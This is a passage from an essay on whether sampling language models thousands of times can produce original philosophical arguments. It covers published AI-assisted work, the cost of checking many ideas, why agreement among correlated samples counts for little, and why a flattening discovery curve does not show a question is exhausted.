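Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist at Imperial College London who also works for Google, has had a better experience. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he asks how the idea of consciousness might apply to a chatbot without a body. He says that conversations with Claude, one of them 43,000 words long, inspired much of the content. He suggests that models could be "worthy partners in philosophical discussion", and reports that a web search found no source for many of the most striking phrases.

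A new phrase is not necessarily a new idea, as the renamed research methods show. Shanahan points out that the model kept returning to the same motif, contrasting flowing time with a series of separate mirrors, pools, crystals or windows, each containing a trace of those before it. He considers the motif worth borrowing, and it may well be, but the four images would probably count as one idea. His success also came from long conversations in which he supplied the questions, the philosophical background and the judgement, so it is weak evidence of what thousands of unsupervised samples would produce.

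The best-known published case is an article written mostly by Claude, which *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, knowingly published in 2026. The philosopher who submitted it describes the process in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* (Goldstein). He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, much as a heavy-handed supervisor might with a doctoral student. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, reports that his account drew more than 340 comments, many of them furious or delighted. The journal has since banned AI-authored work (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). The article is good evidence that a model can work out a thesis to a publishable standard under close supervision, but it is no evidence that a model can find one, since the philosopher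 supplied it.

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore have since launched a competition for primarily AI-generated essays, with a first prize of $3,000 (Daily Nous, *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*). Philosophers will judge the entries. Their judgments could improve the evidence on single essays, but they won't measure how much a model repeats itself.

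### The case for volume

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects philosophy to become a "capital-intensive discipline" in which AI systems drive a significant portion of research. If he is right, philosophers will be able to buy more attempts at a problem, as mathematicians and programmers already do. Three considerations favour spending some of that capital on many samples.

Low average quality across 4,000 samples matters little to a philosopher if one of them contains an important argument. Product developers reason the same way about their ideas, but they can test the best few by putting them on sale. The philosopher has to recognise the good argument in the list, and both models and experts are weak judges of short proposals.

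A large sample can include rare ideas even when each one is very unlikely to appear. Suppose that a model could produce 100 original arguments about the perfect copy, each with a probability of one in 100,000 per sample (invented figures). Any particular argument has only a 4% chance of appearing in 4,000 samples, but on average about four of the 100 will appear. Models can also make arguments that the human writers they are compared with did not. In the essay study, when Kim and colleagues asked for variety, between 40% and 52% of the models' main arguments in the New York Times debates matched nothing that a human writer in the same debate had argued.

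Finding no match among a debate's writers falls well short of showing that an argument is historically new, because most debates had only a handful of writers. For example, none of the nine writers in one debate argued that the obsession with cleanliness cuts Americans off from authentic human connection, but the idea is familiar. The figure shows that a model can add to what a small panel produces. A literature search would be needed to establish whether those additions are historically new.

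Recombination has produced real philosophy, including Pascal's wager and John Rawls's theory of justice, which joins the old idea of a social contract to a choice made without knowledge of one's own position. A critic who dismisses model output as recombination would have to dismiss these too. Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated* similarly complains that people who deny creativity to models often define it so that only human work can qualify. Its author, who trained as a political theorist, tested whether new models could write a competent paper in his field and concluded that they now write convincing ones.

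The best reply is that the value of a combination depends on which ideas someone joins and what they then do with the result. The thirty assumptions and thirty test cases suggested earlier would make 900 pairs, most of them pointless. Rawls spent decades working out what his combination implied, and a one-paragraph sample stating it might have looked like any other attempt to connect two fields. Recombination could therefore produce original philosophy somewhere in a large set, but that doesn't make it easier to find.

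### The case against volume

Critics can argue that training suppresses the rare positions the researcher is looking for. In the essay study, Kim and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, essays whose main argument appeared in other essays and essays whose main argument was unique. All six favoured the shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates, and eleven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. A model trained to score well with such evaluators would learn to avoid unusual arguments. But some of those arguments may be unusual because they are bad, and so deserve to lose.

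One defense of volume is that a suitable cue can make a rare position common, as the request for varied essays showed. This defense works for positions that the researcher can describe or approach through a constraint, a role or a text. It is weaker for positions that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows which cue would produce them.

A deeper worry is that a new framing may be too improbable under the model to appear in any realistic number of samples. A new framing also usually rejects something the question takes for granted, which models seem unlikely to do. Few of the research ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed replacing an existing component, and Bao and colleagues conclude from scientists' ratings that current models lack the imagination to diverge from existing work or negate it. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* takes a similar view of philosophy.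 It says models can restate classic arguments and thought experiments fairly well, which fits a picture of them as machines for reproducing and adapting existing text.

The researcher can respond by sampling questions as well as answers. One prompt could ask for assumptions that both sides share about the perfect copy, another could ask what would follow if one of them were false, and a third could ask for a better question to replace the original. Applied to the debate of the 1960s, this procedure might have listed "what matters in survival is identity" among the shared assumptions. A model might not have identified that assumption as one worth denying, but the procedure gives transformation a better chance than asking the same question 4,000 times.

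The hardest objection to answer is the time it takes to check the arguments. Suppose that one in 200 distinct arguments is original and important, that an expert reading short versions recognises such an argument 80% of the time, and that the expert wrongly picks out 5% of the others (all invented figures). From 200 arguments, the expert picks out about 11, each with about a 7% chance of being original and important. If it takes a week to develop an argument far enough to tell, each success takes about 13 weeks of work. Generating twenty times as many arguments with the same proportion of good ones brings more successes but doesn't reduce the time needed for each. Reducing the expert's false alarms from 5% to 1% cuts that time to three and a half weeks.

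Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, explains why readers may refuse to help evaluate model-written philosophy. He accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, as Daily Nous reports in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). But readers have limited attention, he argues, and an expert's effort in writing a text is evidence that it deserves some. A list of 200 model-written arguments lacks that evidence.

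A researcher who reads a list of generated ideas, discards most of it, develops one argument, and publishes it under their own name gives readers the usual reason to take it seriously. The ideas still have to be checked, but only one person has to check them all. Generating ideas in volume is therefore most defensible when the person who generates them is also competent to judge them and willing to discard nearly all of them, and least defensible when someone passes the unread list to colleagues or journals.

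### When a thousand samples agree

A large set of samples can look like a survey of opinion. Suppose 3,200 of the 4,000 samples conclude that the perfect copy is someone else. Agreement among 80% of 4,000 competent judges would be impressive if they had reached their views separately. With just 1,000 independent judges, each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion cases.

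Samples from fresh sessions are independent in that no sample affects another, so a large number of them can measure one model's tendencies precisely. With 4,000 samples, a share of 80% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. But all the samples depend on the same training text and post-training, so an error in either can affect every one of them.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

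n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten, and at 0.5 they are worth two. Nobody knows the correlation for samples on personal identity, because measuring it would require a set of philosophical questions with known answers. In the worst case, the model would favour "someone else" in 80% of samples whether or not it was true, and the agreement would then be no evidence at all.

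The 80% agreement may reflect what people have written. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that models' outputs broadly mirror the distribution of views in their training text. The figure would be unreliable even as a survey of the literature, because post-training exaggerates common answers and textbooks can make a view common in print by repeating it.

Using models from several companies only partly solves the problem. In the cleanliness debate, a researcher who asked five models would have gotten the same argument from all five, while two of nine human writers made it.

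Counting premises gives a better idea of how much support a conclusion has than counting samples does. The 900 two-copies samples in the invented set all assume that two people living in different cities can't both have existed before the copying. David Lewis denied this in 1976, arguing that two people who later separate can share their earlier life, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The 900 samples therefore amount to one argument, which is good if Lewis is wrong and needs repair if he is right.

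A researcher can still use the agreement to identify the model's default answer and premise, and then rule them out in the next prompt.

### When the curve goes flat

A discovery curve can look flat while the model could still produce many new arguments, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the question has no more to offer. In the calculation with 100 rare arguments, about 96 would still be missing after 4,000 samples. Together, those 96 would account for only about one sample in 1,000, so the researcher would hardly notice their effect on the curve.

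New ideas can also plateau because of the question being asked. Someone who collected published arguments about personal identity in the early 1960s would have found many defending bodily continuity or memory, and might reasonably have expected later arguments to be similar. Then Wiggins and Parfit changed what people were arguing about. Collecting more answers to the old question would not have revealed how much was missing.

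In the invented example, the researcher's curve flattens at about 200 arguments on whether the copy is the person. The researcher then asks what the person has reason to fear before the scan and draws another 500 samples. Careful reading leaves 60 distinct arguments, 35 of which rest on premises absent from the first run (these figures are also invented). Some concern pain that the copy will remember but the original will not feel, and others concern whether it is rational to fear an event after which all one's projects will be well looked after. The first prompt excluded most of these because it asked about identity.

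To find out how complete a set is, the researcher needs arguments from outside the model. A colleague who hasn't seen the samples could list 30 arguments from the literature, and the researcher could count how many the set contains. If it contains 18, it covers 60% of the list (invented figures), however flat the curve looks. Kim and colleagues' models recovered nearly every argument that several writers had made but only about two thirds of those made by a single writer, so a list of famous arguments would make the set look more complete than it is. Little-known papers make a harder test, and papers published after the model's training ended make the hardest, because the model can't simply repeat them. Even a perfect score would only show that the set covers what philosophers have already thought of.
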